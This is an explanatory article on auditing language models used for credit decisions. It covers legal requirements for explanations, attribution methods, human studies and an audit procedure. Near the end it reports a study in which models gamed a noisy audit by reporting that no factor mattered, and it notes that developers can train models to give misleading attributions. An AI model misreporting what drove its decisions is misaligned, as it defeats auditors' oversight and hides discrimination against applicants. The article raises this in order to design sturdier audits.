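The law requires more than a plausible list of factors. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give specific principal reasons for a rejection, either in the notice or at the applicant's request. Citing internal standards or a failure to reach a qualifying score is not enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, but the lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant. In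 the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people subject to automated decisions a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025) that handing over a complex formula is not enough, but that explaining the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result might be. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from November 20, 2026, also lets consumers request a clear explanation of a credit assessment that involves automated processing. Gradient scores may help a US lender find the factors to list, but the kind of explanation the Court describes requires running the model on changed data.

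### When the model reasons in text before it answers

Many models write out their reasoning before giving a decision. The final "yes" or "no" may then depend heavily on a sentence in that reasoning, such as "The income is too low for this loan", and very little on the income field directly. A gradient from the answer to the prompt, with the reasoning held fixed, misses the income field's influence through that sentence.

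*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* restores this influence by scoring every generated step as well as the answer. For each step, the method sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. It then multiplies the scores along each path from the prompt to the answer and adds up the paths. Suppose the answer has these scores:

| Explained text | Income | Debt | Sex | Reasoning sentence |
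|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning sentence | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | – |
| Answer, direct scores | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Answer, all paths | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 | – |

Income and sex appear equally important from the direct scores alone, and debt appears irrelevant. When all paths are included, income's score is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.66. The method made several attribution methods more faithful on multi-step reasoning tasks, with average gains of up to 40%. However, setting negative scores to zero can make a field that counted against the answer disappear from the explanation.

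Plain gradients may be good enough for scoring reasoning steps. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) uses them to find a core set of steps in math problems. Gradient × input gave similar results, and integrated gradients produced slightly smaller sets but took much more computation.

An auditor without access to gradients can remove parts of the text instead. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) removes one part of the prompt or reasoning at a time and measures how the log-probability of each later step changes. With ten fields and 30 steps, this takes 40 forward passes plus one for the original text. On grade-school math problems, the scores were up to 15–30% more faithful than those from an earlier masking method, depending on the model. But removing the income field leaves in any sentence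 that repeats the income, so the field's direct score can still be too low.

The most direct test is to change the field and let the model reason again. This takes much longer because the model has to generate a new chain of reasoning each time. Small differences early in the chain can also change the rest. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) found that a few sentences have an outsized influence on what follows, typically those where the model plans or reconsiders an earlier step. A field that affects only the plan could therefore decide the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues had models reason separately about both versions of each application, so their results include such effects.

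### Do people notice what the scores show?

A correct attribution does not help an auditor who misreads it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network on pictures of birds against the sky and dogs in front of bamboo. The network could classify the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy, and the attributions correctly highlighted them.

They then asked 54 people whether a company should sell each of several dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw each model's predictions together with gradients, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients, and rated the model from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For these three methods, in that order, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a normal model and 2, 2 and 3 for a model that relied on the background. Most participants noticed that the second model's highlights were in unexpected places, but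 some still recommended it. With other defects, such as wrong training labels, participants relied mainly on the predictions.

In the 2022 study, 200 participants also rated dog-breed models, but the researchers warned only one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals, to test how people rate models when they don't suspect the problem. Some participants saw SmoothGrad attributions. Others saw either the most influential training images or concept scores, which measure how strongly a model responds to a named concept such as stripes. A control group saw only predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

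| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, none of the explanations led participants to reject the spurious model, although they rated it a point lower than the control group did. With a warning, only those who saw concept scores rejected it. An auditor who already suspects a particular field is therefore in a much better position than one who hopes the scores will reveal an unexpected problem.

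*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation. Such a measure can show that an explanation contains the necessary information, but not that a person would notice it.

More recent evidence suggests that additional information can make matters worse. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026), 83 people saw a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam. It predicts failure for every Black man and success for everyone else. One group saw the candidate's details and the prediction, a second also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw all of this plus charts and profiles of similar candidates.

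In the study by Correll and colleagues, all the information was accurate, but none of it showed which fields the model used. The third group agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with 70% for the other two. In the first group, 12 of 28 participants raised concerns about race or gender, more than in either of the others. Nobody fully identified the rule. The study did not show participants attribution scores, so its results apply to the material around the scores. A report that lists the value of every field may lead readers to think the model uses all of them.

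### What each test costs

Scoring all ten fields of a row takes one forward and one backward pass, roughly the compute of two forward passes. Resampling the ten fields with 20 values each takes 200 forward passes, about 100 times as much compute, but it measures the effect on the answer directly.

An auditor rarely needs to try 20 values for every field in every row. To show with 95% confidence that a field flips the answer in fewer than 1% of redraws, the auditor can redraw it once in each of 300 randomly chosen rows and check that the answer never changes. If the flip rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no flips in n independent redraws would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at about n = 300. Twenty redraws in a single row give much weaker evidence, because seeing no flips would still be consistent with a flip rate of up to 14% for that row.

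Gradients save the most work when there are many fields. The table compares resampling every field with scoring 300 rows with gradients and then resampling only the selected fields. It assumes 300 redraws per field and a selection of either 6 fields out of 10 or 20 out of 200. The totals include the runs on unmodified rows.

| Fields in the row | Resample every field | Score first, then resample selected fields |
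|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,300 passes | 2,400 passes |
| 200 | 60,300 passes | 6,600 passes |

Using gradients to choose which fields to test saves too little on a ten-field application to justify the risk of leaving out a field that matters, but it could make auditing a long medical record feasible. Gradients are also useful if a company lets an auditor inspect a model's internals but permits only a few queries, since RelP helped most in Pando when there were only three labeled rows. They require access to the weights or to a service that returns gradients, so auditors can't use them on most commercial models.

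An auditor should use resampling instead of gradients whenever the conclusion will affect someone, for example when reporting that a lender's model ignores sex or telling an applicant why the model rejected them.

### A procedure for an audit

An auditor with access to the weights can use gradients to decide what to test first. This starts with scoring several hundred rows, including many with each answer, because a field may score high for only one answer, as mpg did in Pando. Keeping the individual scores as well as the averages is useful because a field that matters only for self-employed applicants could have a low average but high scores in those applicants' rows.

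If the developer fine-tuned an open model, the auditor can then run the same rows through the original model and compare each field's two scores. Both models read the same tokens in the same order, so this should remove much of the effect of token count and position. These scores are invented:

| Field | Audited model | Original model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | 30 | 25 | 1.2 |
| Income | 28 | 10 | 2.8 |
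| Credit history | 9 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Sex | 4 | 3.6 | 1.1 |

The loan amount has the highest score, but fine-tuning barely changed that score, so income and credit history are better candidates for testing. The ratios are best compared with one another, since fine-tuning can make a model more sensitive to every field. The ratio of 1.1 for sex does not show that the model ignores sex, because the ratio would also be close to 1 if the original model already favored men and fine-tuning left this unchanged. Zhong and colleagues did not test comparing scores before and after fine-tuning, but their scores for the same field in models that use it and models that don't suggest that the comparison could help.

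Next, the auditor resamples the highest-scoring fields and every protected field, whatever its score. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, show why the auditor should not choose fields by score alone. They study a model that reports how much each factor influenced its answer and loses points if a check contradicts the report. A true report also loses points on average, because a check with only a few reruns is noisy. If changing a factor flips the answer half the time and the auditor reruns the model three times, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.5 / 3 = 0.083.

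If auditors check factors in proportion to their reported importance, the model can avoid this loss by reporting that nothing mattered. Giving every factor a minimum chance of being checked removes this incentive. When told the payoffs explicitly, five commercial language models switched between reporting honestly and reporting that nothing mattered almost exactly as the theory predicts.

A developer who knows that auditors test only high-scoring fields has an incentive to make protected fields score low. Adebayo and colleagues noted in 2020 that attributions are easy to manipulate, and developers can train models so that their attributions mislead. Dividing the redraws among fields in proportion to score would also leave protected fields with too few. If sex has 5% of the total score, it would get 100 of 2,000 redraws, and no flips in 100 would still be consistent with a flip rate of 3%.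 The auditor should therefore set aside 300 redraws for each protected field before dividing the rest.

For a protected field, the direction of the flips matters as well as their number. Arcuschin and colleagues use McNemar's test, which compares the number of applications approved only in the first version, b, with the number approved only in the second, c:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c).

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level for a single test, and the threshold should be stricter when testing many fields. In the study's religion example, the difference of 3.7 percentage points over 2,500 applications is a net change of about 92 decisions. The reported p-value implies that roughly 350 decisions differed in all, about 220 in one direction and 130 in the other, so the sentence about religion may have affected far more applicants than the net change.

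Some of those decisions might have changed anyway, because a model that samples its reasoning can give different answers to the same application. The auditor should rerun some unmodified rows to measure how often this happens. The auditor can use fewer queries by stopping early when the evidence is already clear or unlikely to become clear. Arcuschin and colleagues saved about a third of their queries this way.

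The replacement values matter too. When Pawar and colleagues tested models that rate the risk of user prompts, they replaced the factor the model had ranked first. A very different value changed the rating 71% of the time, but a similar one changed it only 31%.

The last step is to test fields together, since changing one at a time cannot detect interactions. Four leading fields and two protected ones give six pairs of leading fields and eight pairs that combine a leading field with a protected one. At 300 redraws each, these 14 pairs take 4,200 runs. The auditor can also keep one field and take all the others from another applicant. This can reveal that two problems are each enough for a rejection, because the applicant is still rejected when either one is kept.

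Pairs are not enough to find a feature that the model combines from many fields. The auditor should therefore also compare approval rates between groups and check which of the leading fields predict the protected attribute. If first name, job, working hours and marital status together predict sex, the auditor can copy all four from an applicant of the other sex and see whether the answer changes. A change would show that the model depends on one or more of these fields, but the cause could be the job itself rather than what it indicates about sex. Repeating the test with applicants of the other sex who have the same job would help to distinguish these explanations.
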